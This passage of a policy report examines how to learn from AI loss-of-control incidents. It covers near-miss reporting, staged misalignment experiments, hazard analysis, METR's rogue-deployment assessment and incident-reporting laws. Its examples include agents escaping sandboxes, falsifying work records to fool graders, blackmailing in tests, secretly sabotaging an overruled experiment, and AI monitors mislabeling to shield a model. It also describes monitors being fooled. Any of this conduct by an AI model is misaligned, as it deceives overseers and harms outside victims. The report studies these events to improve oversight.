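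Bouke reports that the United Nations' scientific panel on AI treated the Hugging Face attack as an early warning of loss of human control and called for incident reporting like that in aviation and medicine. In the United States, pilots and air traffic controllers can send confidential reports of near misses to the Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA runs the system, so reports do not go straight to the industry's regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration. NASA removes identifying details and warns others of the hazard. A pilot who promptly reports an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty, but this protection does not cover accidents or crimes.

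Reporting near misses is useful for AI mainly because they are more common than disasters and often have the same causes. IST describes an OpenAI model that spent about an hour finding a flaw in its sandbox so it could post a proposed code change publicly, although it had been told to report results only on Slack. The direct harm was slight, but other developers with similar sandboxes would have had good reason to check them. Likewise, a report of the open connection in Anthropic's January test could have protected Google, Meta and OpenAI, whose models later got out of exercises built by the same partner.

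But nobody noticed that connection in January. Aviation reporting relies on people who were present and knew that something had gone wrong, whereas an agent can work for 30 hours without a human watching. None of the agents that METR studied at OpenAI raised the alarm either. Developers have an advantage over airlines because transcripts record nearly everything an agent did. Automated searches of those transcripts could take the place of witnesses if developers ran them routinely.

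Anonymity is also harder to provide than in aviation, because thousands of pilots fly similar aircraft but only a few companies build the most capable models. The two anonymous incidents in METR's catalogue came from an assessment with four participating companies, and readers might have identified the source from a little more detail. In aviation, protection from penalties mainly covers individuals who made honest mistakes. Extending it to an AI developer would protect the organisation that chose the task, removed the filters and decided how closely to watch. It would be better to protect employees and outside testers who report problems, while still holding the company responsible for any harm.

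A reporting scheme would also need to define a near miss. Aviation can use minimum distances between aircraft. For AI agents, the closest equivalent is probably an attempt to go out of scope that was blocked by a barrier, but only 11 of the 102 evaluations in Bouke's audit fully distinguish blocked attempts from successful ones. Lessons from AI incidents may also go out of date faster than lessons from aviation, since an aircraft design can remain in service for decades and an AI model for perhaps a year. Findings about barriers, such as an internal service with a hidden route to the internet, should last longer than findings about how a particular model behaves.

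Aviation can calculate accident rates because accidents must be reported and airlines record how many hours they fly. AI developers could provide the equivalent of flight hours by publishing how many agent runs they conduct, how many had internet access and how many were monitored. Near-miss reports would not be enough to calculate an incident rate. Pilots choose whether to file them, so the number of reports depends on willingness to report as well as on danger.

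## What hypothetical scenarios add to the record

Even a complete record of incidents would cover only failures that have already happened. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) points out that the historical rate of catastrophic loss of control is zero. Safeguard designers can't conclude much from that rate.

The worst failures may be too rare to have appeared yet. If something never happens in n independent trials, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts found four break-ins and no catastrophe. Even if the search missed no catastrophes and the runs were typical, the rate of catastrophic failure could be as high as one in 160 million. A service handling a million runs a day would reach 160 million runs in just over five months.

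The worst failures may also depend on abilities that models do not yet have. In early 2026, METR found that agents were noticeably weaker at stealth and at anticipating an opponent than at engineering. Incidents caused by these agents are poor evidence of what more skilful agents would do.

Learning from incidents only works if people can recover from the first one. OpenAI could extend its monitoring after July because it still controlled its systems. Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack, called it "a major warning shot" in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026) and warned that it might be the last.

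Hypothetical scenarios can fill some of these gaps, but how much they can support depends on how people construct them:

| Kind of scenario | What it can support | What it cannot establish |
|---|---|---|
| Argued scenario | An outcome follows from stated assumptions | How likely the outcome is |
| Staged experiment | A particular model will do something under particular conditions | How often it would do so in real use |
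| Hazard analysis | A safeguard is missing or would act too late | Which hazards are most likely |

### Argued scenarios

An early example is *How Rogue AIs may Arise* (2023), by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. He defined a potentially rogue AI as an autonomous system that could cause catastrophic harm to a large fraction of humanity, a much stricter standard than acting outside its scope.

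His argument begins with two hypotheses. The first is that human-level machine intelligence is possible because brains are biological machines. The second is that a computer that learned as well as a person would surpass people, because it could copy itself, pool what the copies learned, and read far more than any human. If both are true, somebody could build a superintelligent system that pursues goals. The system might treat people as competitors or obstacles unless its goals reliably included human well-being.

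Bengio accepts that a possible scenario may never happen. But he argues that nobody knows how to align an AI system well enough when it is much more powerful than the people around it, and that a slight misalignment does more damage in such a system.

Bengio describes several ways AI could cause disaster. A malicious person might build a rogue AI on purpose. A system with a harmless goal might adopt a harmful subgoal, such as taking over computers to work faster. A system might also learn to cheat on its reward and then do anything to keep receiving it. He compares this to a company that maximises profit by finding loopholes and lobbying to change the law, instead of providing the useful products society wants.

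Bengio wrote this when language models had, in his words, "little or no agency", so he could not have fitted his account to the 2026 incidents. That makes the similarities more impressive, although researchers already knew that simpler systems cheated on their rewards. His argument is a good reason to watch for cheating and harmful subgoals, but he does not estimate how likely any of these routes is, and his most serious conclusions concern systems much more capable than today's.

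### Staged experiments

Experimenters can test part of such an argument by putting a model in a fictional situation and recording what it does. The best-known example is Anthropic's 2025 study of agentic misalignment, which occurs when an agent acts on its own motives against the people it works for. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic placed 16 leading models in simulated companies, where they could read emails and act on their own. When something threatened their goals or continued operation, models from every major provider sometimes took harmful action, including blackmail and leaking defence blueprints. The highest blackmail rate was 96%.

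Fortune (2025) reported that the researchers saw the consistency across providers as a sign of a fundamental risk. But Anthropic stressed that it had limited the models' choices to force them to act in certain ways. The 96% figure therefore shows what a model did when it had few other ways to protect its goal. It doesn't estimate how often agents blackmail people in real use.

Shaffer Shane and colleagues summarise a broader criticism that many such experiments poorly reflect real settings. Some may even encourage a model to play an evil AI. They want researchers to distinguish more clearly between what a model can do and what it tends to do.

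A follow-up study, *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026), used more ordinary-looking work but still searched deliberately for failures. In one scenario, managers had overruled a research agent's objection to an experiment. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 of 20 runs, secretly in 11. In one secret case, it disabled the key step, reported success, and admitted the change only when a colleague asked directly. Of the 11 other models, only Kimi K2.6 interfered secretly, in one run. Several often blocked the experiment but told the team, which is also unauthorised but much easier for staff to correct.

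With 20 runs per model, these rates are rough. The 95% confidence interval for Gemini's rate of secret interference is about 34% to 74%, and a model that never did it in 20 runs could still do it up to about 16% of the time. Lynch and colleagues also developed the scenario by testing it mainly on Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, so another version might have led a different model to interfere.

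Gemini suggested in 12 of its 20 runs that the scenario might be a test, but it interfered secretly about as often in those runs as in the others. In a separate experiment, when Anthropic suppressed the internal signs that Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised a test, the model's blackmail rate in the 2025 scenario rose from zero to about 7%. A contrived scenario can therefore hide bad behaviour as well as provoke it.

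Staged experiments are most useful for finding specific faults and testing fixes. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) followed up the 2025 results, and Lynch and colleagues report that Anthropic has since made substantial progress on the original blackmail tests. But a fix for one scenario may not carry over to another. Anthropic published *Teaching Claude Why* in May 2026, while Claude models were breaking into real companies during security tests.

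Experiments can also reveal a fault before it appears in an incident. Lynch and colleagues showed AI auditors a model that had refused its operator's instructions on ethical grounds, and asked them to judge whether it had followed those instructions. The correct label was "non-compliant", but the researchers told the auditors that this label would lead to the model being trained not to refuse. Claude Opus 4.6 gave the wrong label in all ten runs and Sonnet 4.6 in seven of ten, while GPT-5.4 never did. When the researchers reversed the consequences, none of the three gave a wrong label in 30 runs.

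An AI monitor that shares an agent's objections might choose not to report the agent. Nothing like this appears in the published incidents, but it matters to anyone who uses one AI model to monitor another. Developers could reduce the risk by not telling the monitor what happens as a result of its labels, or by adding a monitor from a different company.

### Hazard analysis step by step

Hazard analysis begins with the system around the agent. In *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) adapt an approach that safety engineers have used for decades. STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes) is a theory of accidents that treats safety as a control problem, in which a person, team or machine has to keep a process within safe limits. STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) is the procedure for finding how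 that control could fail. Older methods mostly look for broken parts, but STPA can also find accidents in which every part works as designed.

The procedure has four steps:

1. **Define the losses and hazards.** A loss is an outcome that the people concerned consider unacceptable. A hazard is a state of the system that could lead to a loss in bad conditions.
2. **Draw the control structure.** The diagram shows who can give orders to whom, and what information comes back.
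3. **List the unsafe control actions.** For each order, the analyst asks what would happen if the controller failed to give it, gave it unnecessarily, gave it at the wrong time, or kept it in force for the wrong length of time.
4. **Trace the causes.** The analyst works backwards from each unsafe action to find out why a controller might take it.

Barrett and colleagues demonstrate this with an imaginary intelligence agency that uses an AI agent to read suspects' chats for bomb threats. In one of the unsafe actions they identify, staff withdraw a faulty agent, wrongly decide it is safe, and put it back to work. OpenAI made much the same mistake seven months later, when it resumed its tests on 7 July.

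### An agent with access to a company's code

Carlucci and colleagues apply STPA to a coding agent inside a typical AI developer, which they reconstruct from public documents. They concentrate on two losses, the leak of proprietary information and the loss of human control over the company's code or infrastructure. The hazard they examine is a mismatch between the safeguards and what the agent can do.

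The control structure has three controllers. A safety and security team oversees the engineers and the agent, an engineer gives the agent tasks, and the agent changes the code. Feedback comes through logs, monitoring scores and the agent's own explanations.

One of the safety team's orders is to stop the agent. Carlucci and colleagues focus on a stop that comes too late, but the other three questions in STPA also reveal problems:

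| How the stop order could fail | What happens | Possible cause | Possible safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| The team never gives it | The agent keeps running after a warning | Staff think the activity is harmless | A rule that pauses the agent by default |
| The team gives it unnecessarily | The agent leaves an important repair half done | Staff cannot see what the agent is doing | Software that can undo unfinished changes |
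| The team gives it too late | Harmful code is already in use | The monitor reads only finished sessions | A hold on new code until the monitor has checked it |
| The team lifts it too soon | The agent resumes with the same access | Staff fixed one flaw and overlooked others | Separate approval for restarting |

The late stop is easy to express as a sum. The team can prevent the harm only if:

detection time + decision time + stopping time < time until harm

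Suppose the monitor flags a session 30 minutes after it ends, staff take another 30 minutes to decide, and stopping the agent takes one minute. If the agent's code goes live 20 minutes after the session ends, the stop comes 41 minutes too late. Halving the first two delays would still leave it 11 minutes late. Holding the code until the monitor has checked it and staff have dealt with any alert would keep it from going live before they can act. Neither the monitor nor the staff failed in this example, so testing them separately would not reveal the problem.

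Carlucci and colleagues attribute late stops to slow procedures and to missing or delayed information. Both contributed to OpenAI's slow response in the summer. This supports the method only modestly, because delay is a common cause of accidents and would appear in almost any hazard analysis.

A search for gaps in developers' published safety frameworks found that they name someone who can expand an agent's deployment, but nobody who can cut it back. Companies may have assigned this authority privately, but outsiders cannot check. The finding is useful because a developer can fix the gap quickly, without first establishing how likely a disaster is.

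STPA doesn't rank hazards by likelihood, and different analysts may produce different lists. Carlucci and colleagues used a language model to generate candidate causes, which may have affected which causes they considered. Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that no such method is guaranteed to find every hazard. Their analysis excludes interactions between several agents, so it would have missed the message board at the centre of OpenAI's case. Operators should repeat the analysis whenever they add agents, shared services or new permissions.

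### Rogue deployments

METR's work on rogue deployments is the best link between the incident record and these hypotheticals. A rogue deployment is one or more agents running on computing resources without their developer's knowledge or permission. In February and March 2026, METR assessed whether the most capable internal agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could create one, considering the agents' means, motive and opportunity.

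METR's *Progress Report* (2026) states that agents could complete software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, provided progress was easy to check, but that they were significantly weaker at strategic judgement and stealth.

Agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish the task or appear to have finished it. But outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious action to gain long-term power. METR gave little weight to staged demonstrations of misalignment and relied more on real incidents, including the 44 in its catalogue.

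To study opportunity, a METR researcher spent several weeks inside Anthropic acting as a hostile model. The researcher disabled or fooled the company's monitors with modest effort, but the monitors would have caught the attempts almost immediately if they had also read the researcher's notes and brainstorming. The best models had to write out their reasoning to solve hard problems, so METR concluded that it would be very difficult for them to defeat the monitors undetected.

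METR found that agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal rogue deployment, but that they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept one going against a high-priority effort to shut it down. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

This conclusion is more useful to designers than a single estimate of catastrophic risk, because they can act on each part. Limits on computing resources and credentials reduce the means, better training may weaken the motive, and monitoring reduces the opportunity. Developers can also update each part separately. For example, AISI's December finding that models are becoming harder to monitor weakens METR's reassurance about opportunity.

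OpenAI's July case is the closest real test so far. Its agents ran code on other companies' servers, regained internet access after a repair, and went unnoticed for days. This suggests that METR was right to expect agents to become better at starting something without their developer's knowledge. But OpenAI had launched the agents itself, and no published account describes an agent running a copy of its model elsewhere. The activity ended when the company shut down the tests and the models, which is consistent with METR's view that agents could not withstand a serious effort to stop them, although these agents may never have tried to resist.

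### How the scenarios compare with the 2026 cases

| Failure that people had described in advance | Kind of scenario | In the 2026 cases |
|---|---|---|
| Cheating to raise a score | Argued | Yes, most clearly at OpenAI |
| Gathering money or access as a step towards a task | Argued | Yes, on a small scale |
| Knowingly disregarding limits | Staged | Yes, at several developers |
| Stopping an agent too late, or restarting it too soon | Hazard analysis | Yes, at OpenAI |
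| Blackmail or sabotage to avoid being shut down | Staged | No published case |
| Lasting goals of the agent's own | Argued | No published case |
| Durable resistance to shutdown | Rogue deployment | No published case |

The cases that match Bengio's harmful subgoals were quite mundane. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 tried to use payment credentials and find cryptocurrency because it needed a phone number to register an email address. It stopped looking for money when a free email service worked. Some of OpenAI's agents went further and collected credentials that might help other agents. This is closer to seeking power for its own sake, but their group was still mainly trying to cheat on a test.

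The agents' deception also had a limited purpose. Ryan Greenblatt (2026), who investigated the OpenAI case for Redwood Research, describes attempts to tamper with logs as part of a plan to trick the scorer. Anthropic found no sign that its models had tried to conceal evidence or evade oversight. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 repeatedly tried to abandon its task, which is hard to reconcile with a drive to keep running.

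This is fairly good evidence that the agents did not need lasting goals to do what they did, but weaker evidence that they had none. In the published cases, nobody told an agent that its developer was about to shut it down or retrain it, so most agents had no particular reason to resist. An agent with goals of its own might also hide them, and the investigators mostly had to rely on what agents wrote and did.

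The closest real event to the 2025 blackmail scenario is the Matplotlib case, in which an agent publicly shamed the maintainer who had rejected its code. Lynch and colleagues interpret this as an attempt to coerce him into changing his mind. The agent was protecting its code rather than its own existence, but the case suggests that coercion can also occur outside contrived tests.

The incidents also show where the scenarios need correcting. Bengio foresaw that copies of a superintelligent AI could pool what they learned, but OpenAI's agents did something similar without being superintelligent, by leaving each other messages. Stories about rogue AI also tend to leave out ordinary causes, such as a faulty prompt or a connection left open, so a safeguard plan based only on scenarios could easily have neglected them.

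### Slow loss of control through dependence

Incident reports are least useful when people lose control without any single incident. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo et al., 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. By this definition, people can lose control without an AI gaining it. If a company's staff forget how to run its systems without agents, they have lost some control even if every agent does exactly what they ask.

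Chin and colleagues also discuss gradual disempowerment, an idea Jan Kulveit and others proposed in 2025. The economy, culture and governments now have to respond to people partly because they depend on people's work. If AI systems take over more of that work, these institutions could drift away from what people want, until people can no longer meaningfully influence them.

Something similar could happen on a smaller scale within a company. Barrett and colleagues describe managers who know they should take an AI system offline but won't, because the business depends on it or they have staked their reputations on it. A period without incidents can also persuade people that a safeguard was unnecessary, when they may only have been lucky.

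Carlucci and colleagues describe how several safeguards can weaken together. Staff grant more exceptions, remove alerts that seem useless, and leave review rules unchanged as agents write more code. Each decision may be reasonable, but they all reduce the margin for error. People also come to judge the agent's later work against its earlier code and tests, so any bias in those becomes harder to notice.

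Suppose ten reviewers each spend six hours a day checking code, for a total of 3,600 minutes. They have 20 minutes per change if there are 180 changes a day, but only two if agents raise the number to 1,800. Every change still gets a human review, and no agent has acted outside its scope, so there is no rogue incident to report.

Stix and colleagues describe a possible "state of vulnerability", in which AI systems have enough access, permissions and ability to cause a loss of control once something triggers it. They think society will probably reach this state because economic and strategic pressures encourage wider use of AI. They also argue that solving alignment would not remove the danger, since an ordinary malfunction could be the trigger. Their argument is a good reason to limit agents' permissions even if the agents seem well behaved, but it does not establish how soon such a state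 might arise.

The evidence for slow loss of control is mostly theoretical. Carlucci and colleagues worked from public documents and have not confirmed that safeguards are drifting at any real company. Chin and colleagues define loss of control very broadly and accept that, by their definition, it has existed for a long time. A designer would need something more specific to measure.

Carlucci and colleagues suggest several measures, including how much code agents write compared with how much reviewers can check, the time between an alert and a response, and the number and age of exceptions to security rules. Developers could publish summaries and give the details to an auditor in confidence, because full publication might expose weaknesses. Unlike an incident count, these figures could reveal a problem before it causes an incident.

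A company could also test its dependence on agents by switching them off for a day, starting with less critical work. It would learn which services fail, how long people take to restore them, and whether staff can still do the work the agents have taken over.

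## Incident laws and official commitments tested against the cases

California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have passed laws that require developers of the most capable AI models to report serious incidents. But developers disclosed most of the summer's cases voluntarily, and probably none of the three American laws would have required them to.

### What California's law covers

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to developers of frontier models, meaning general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Under the text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical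 injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

Four kinds of event qualify:

- **Weights:** someone accesses, changes or copies a frontier model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) without authorisation, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- **Catastrophe:** harm results from "the materialization of a catastrophic risk".
- **Loss of control:** loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
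- **Deception:** a frontier model deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour, and must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk".

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model helping to make a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

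Amendments to the bill narrowed some of these categories to incidents that result in harm, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

### The Hugging Face case, clause by clause

SB 53's weights and loss-of-control clauses both require an injury, and no published account of the Hugging Face attack mentions one, so neither clause applies. SB 53 does not define loss of control, so lawyers could argue about whether several days of undetected activity amounts to one, but the clause would still not apply without an injury.

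The catastrophe clause comes closer to applying. OpenAI's agents carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and evaded their developer's control, and the definition covers both. But the known losses are far below $1 billion. The clause refers only to "harm", so someone could argue that a small loss from a potentially catastrophic risk is enough. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, read it as requiring harm on a catastrophic scale. Their reading is more natural, because a risk of mass harm materialises only when the mass harm occurs.

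The remaining clause, on deception, has several parts. When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, it was unclear whether the agents had hidden anything from OpenAI. The August investigations found that some agents had falsified records of their work, so they probably did deceive their developer.

It is less clear that the agents used deception to subvert "controls or monitoring". They escaped their sandboxes by exploiting software flaws, which defeated a control but did not necessarily involve deception. They falsified records mainly to fool the grader, which is not obviously a control or a monitor. OpenAI found no attempt that changed the logs its monitors read.

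SB 53's exclusion for evaluations probably does not apply to the one OpenAI was running. The law's text excludes only evaluations designed to elicit "this behavior", which here means deceiving the developer, and OpenAI's test was designed to elicit software exploits. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports, however, that SB 53 expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

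Arnold and Llerena think the requirement of increased catastrophic risk is the hardest to meet, because an attack with limited losses and no injuries is far less severe than a mass-casualty event. But about 700 agents broke into another company before their developer noticed, which is new evidence of what such agents could do to a more important target. The requirement also doesn't give a baseline for "increased". A developer could compare the risk with its own earlier estimate, its older models or other companies' models, and reach a different answer each time.

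The case for mandatory reporting is arguable but weak. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services told a state hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold". OpenAI did not publish its full account until 26 August, so Snow may not have known about the falsified records.

The deadline is unclear too, because it depends on when a developer discovers an incident. On 20 July, OpenAI connected its tests to the attack on Hugging Face, which would make a report due by 4 August. But on 27 June, its responders had already traced a break-in on its own network to the test. Counting from then, the 15 days would have ended on 12 July, during the attack on Hugging Face. A 72-hour deadline would have ended on 30 June, a week before OpenAI resumed testing. A faster report might have helped, but it would have been required only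 if the definition of an incident covered an internal break-in with no injuries.

The other cases are easier to classify. The Anthropic, Google and Meta break-ins injured nobody, and no published account describes those models deceiving their developers to get around controls. AISI's agents deceived outsiders, but the clause covers only deception of the developer.

### Faster reports and outside audits

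New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the start of 2027 too. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026), the New York law gives large developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. But Arnold and Llerena found that all three states define a critical safety incident identically, so New York will mostly get quicker reports of the same narrow set of events.

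Illinois's main addition is an annual independent audit of large developers, starting in 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026) by the law firm Morrison Foerster. Auditors will check whether a company follows its own published safety framework. *Show Your Work*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, notes that New York's legislature had passed a similar requirement but dropped it after months of negotiation.

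An audit can find a weakness before it causes an incident. An auditor at OpenAI might have noticed that the monitors reading agents' reasoning did not cover the security tests. But this would have counted as a failure only if OpenAI's framework had promised to monitor those tests, so a company with a vague framework will pass more easily.

California has no equivalent check. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) points out that enforcement depends on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said in August that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying".

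State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the Hugging Face attack. SB 1047 would have required annual outside audits and a way to shut models down, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. Wiener has an interest in defending his bill, and he did not say which clause would have applied.

### The European duty

The EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones, to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack to the office, but the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* argues that it was uncertain whether the Act required the report.

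Legislators wrote the definition of a serious incident before they added the rules on general-purpose models. The definition covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental-rights obligations, and serious harm to property or the environment. Only harm to property could plausibly fit the Hugging Face attack, but "property" here seems to mean physical objects.

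The Commission's guidelines go further and include serious cybersecurity breaches. So does the code of practice, which companies can voluntarily sign and follow to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI has signed the code, which requires a company to report when its model's involvement leads "directly or indirectly" to such a breach. Neither document binds a court, and neither states plainly that the model can be the attacker as well as the target. The Institute for Law & AI thinks it can, partly because the guidelines give the example of a model copying out its own weights.

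Stix and colleagues note that the code also lists loss of control among the systemic risks that signatories must assess and mitigate. Its definition does not require the loss to be permanent, so it could apply to a temporary escape. But this duty does not by itself require signatories to report each event. The current text leaves unclear whether loss of control is reportable in its own right, so the Institute for Law & AI wants the AI Office to make it so.

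The Act is also limited mainly to models on the EU market. OpenAI did not intend to release the research model that did most of the damage. GPT-5.6 Sol, which also took part, became publicly available on 9 July, two days before agents entered Hugging Face's production systems. Its involvement probably brought the whole incident under the Act. If the research model had acted alone, OpenAI might not have had to report the incident.

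In May, OpenAI's agents flooded the public software registry RubyGems with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. OpenAI did not report the incident. The company has not said whether it reported the June breach of an Australian government portal.

Article 73 of the Act separately requires providers of high-risk AI systems to notify national authorities of serious incidents, according to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance on Reporting Serious AI Incidents* (2025). This duty concerns the use of those systems, so it applies poorly to a developer's security tests.

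The table applies the two main definitions to the summer's cases. New York and Illinois would give the same results as California.

| Case | California's definition | EU duty, as the Commission interprets it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | Probably not covered; the deception clause is arguable | Probably covered, through GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Anthropic: software package, mistaken company | Not covered | Probably covered if the models were on the EU market |
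| Anthropic: wide scan | Not covered | Doubtful, because the model was internal |
| AISI | Not covered | Unclear, because the main attack failed |
| Google and Meta | Not covered | Depends on whether the models were on the EU market |

### What the laws leave out

The most important gap concerns near misses. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) defines an incident as an event that caused or could have caused real-world harm. Every case in the table meets that definition.

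The Institute for Law & AI has proposed more specific wording for California, where an executive order directs officials to recommend changes to SB 53. Developers would have to report whenever a model circumvents their controls or carries out an autonomous cyberattack, even if no harm results. Staff can observe these events directly, without judging whether catastrophic risk has increased. The proposal would cover all the break-ins, and its clause on near misses should cover AISI's case.

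Requiring a separate report for every successful circumvention in training could give officials more reports than they could read, because models may circumvent controls very often. Some models in Anthropic's re-enactments tried to leave their sandboxes in most runs. A better rule might require developers to report immediately when an agent reaches an outsider's system or gains administrator access to the developer's own, and to report periodic totals for everything else.

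SB 53 covers models that a company uses only internally. Large developers must also send the state summaries of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. But the law sets no minimum standard for these assessments, so a developer that assesses risk less carefully has less to report. Even published commitments can be hard to enforce. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of failing to publish loss-of-control assessments it had committed to publishing.

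SB 53 does not require testing partners or government testers to report incidents, although any member of the public may do so. Irregular and AISI could therefore have stayed silent. A developer must report a qualifying incident if a partner tells it about one, but the law does not require partners to inform developers or developers to look for incidents. For Anthropic's January incident, the reporting period would have begun only when staff found it in August. The Institute for Law & AI recommends requiring companies to maintain reasonable detection procedures, so that they do not benefit from failing to look.

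SB 53 does not require a developer to warn the victims either. California requires hacked companies to disclose data breaches, as KQED notes, but they can't disclose a breach they haven't noticed. A duty to warn victims would add little work, because a developer investigating an incident has to identify the affected systems anyway.

The state laws also do not specify how companies must investigate an incident or what evidence they must keep, according to LaRoche's *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* (2026). IST reports that after the Hugging Face attack, a group of state attorneys general instructed OpenAI to preserve its records. GovAI's September policy brief, *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, recommends specifying what developers must preserve and requiring independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. The preserved evidence should include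 the model itself, which METR could not test in OpenAI's case.

These laws largely do not cover smaller and openly available models. Matias and Zhang (2026) argue in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that this is a mistake. They cite a University of Toronto demonstration from June in which publicly available models powered a computer worm that adapted as it spread. The demonstration showed misuse rather than a rogue incident, but it suggests that training compute is a poor guide to which agents can do damage.

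The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, might fill part of the gap. The Institute for Law & AI sees a plausible case for applying it to these incidents, but courts would have to decide whose intent counts when an agent breaks into a system that nobody told it to attack. The institute wants Congress to extend the law to developers who recklessly cause unauthorised access. The extension would give developers a direct reason to check their sandboxes, whereas a reporting duty applies only after something has gone wrong. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has announced an investigation into the OpenAI case.

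### The White House Accord and the UN panel

The United States has no comprehensive federal AI law, and the White House has relied on voluntary commitments instead. On 29 September 2026, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The administration uses "Super Intelligence" to mean all AI, as Arnold & Porter explained in *What's In A Name?* (November 2026).

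Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The six include all four developers in the summer's cases, but not their testing partner Irregular.

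A safety team with the authority to stop the test could have made a difference at OpenAI on 27 June, when staff understood what the agents were doing but let the test continue. An auditor could check that a safety team has this authority. But the companies must hire their auditors a month before the standards are due, so each company and its auditor may decide what the early audits examine.

The administration has also asked for incident reports. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes how the White House's AI task force responded in October, after Anthropic disclosed its agents' visa applications. The task force told developers to report any incident with their models at once and to deal promptly with the damage. It put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing a reporting process. Three federal agencies then published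 voluntary practices for handling incidents during training.

The demand is much broader than the state laws because it would cover every case in the table. It is also harder to enforce, though SB 53 offers an unusual way to change that. California can accept a federal law, regulation or guidance document in place of its own reporting rules if the federal standard is at least roughly as strict. A developer that chooses this option and then fails to meet the federal standard violates California law. Voluntary federal guidance could therefore become enforceable if it were strict enough and developers opted in.

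Bouke describes the UN scientific panel's recommendation for incident reporting like that in aviation and medicine, though no company has to follow it. The problem it addresses is international. American models attacked real people during a British government test, and OpenAI's agents reached an Australian government portal. OpenAI has called for common global standards. The EU AI Act already lets European officials share incident information with other countries under confidentiality agreements, which could be a practical starting point.

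### Objections to heavier duties

A general objection is that it is too early to legislate. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports that the federal government has opposed state rules because it fears overregulation will hold back AI development. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, accepts that acting too soon could entrench ineffective policies, but defends SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later decisions. The law needs changing to serve that purpose, because its reporting duty did not apply to the most important incident of its first year. OpenAI, which had opposed SB 1047, asked California in August to strengthen SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

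Another objection is that nobody has defined the key terms well enough. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) raised this about a proposed framework for frontier AI, noting that officials still had not settled on a definition of a reportable incident under a cybersecurity law Congress passed in 2022. This is a good argument against relying on terms such as "loss of control", but a weaker one against a list of observable events that regulators can update.

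Companies also worry about how much work reporting takes. Reports under SB 53 contain little more than the date, a plain description of the incident and the reason it qualifies. The fuller reports that reformers want would take more work, possibly while staff were still trying to contain an incident. Arnold and Llerena suggest a brief notice at first and a detailed report once the incident is over, with periodic reports for less urgent matters. That seems proportionate, since a developer has to investigate a serious incident anyway.

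Detailed incident reports could help attackers if leaked, and might reveal trade secrets. California exempts these reports from its public-records law and will publish only anonymised totals each year. But other developers with the same weakness may then never hear about it. The Institute for Law & AI proposes confidential alerts to those developers, which would share the useful details with far fewer people than publication would.

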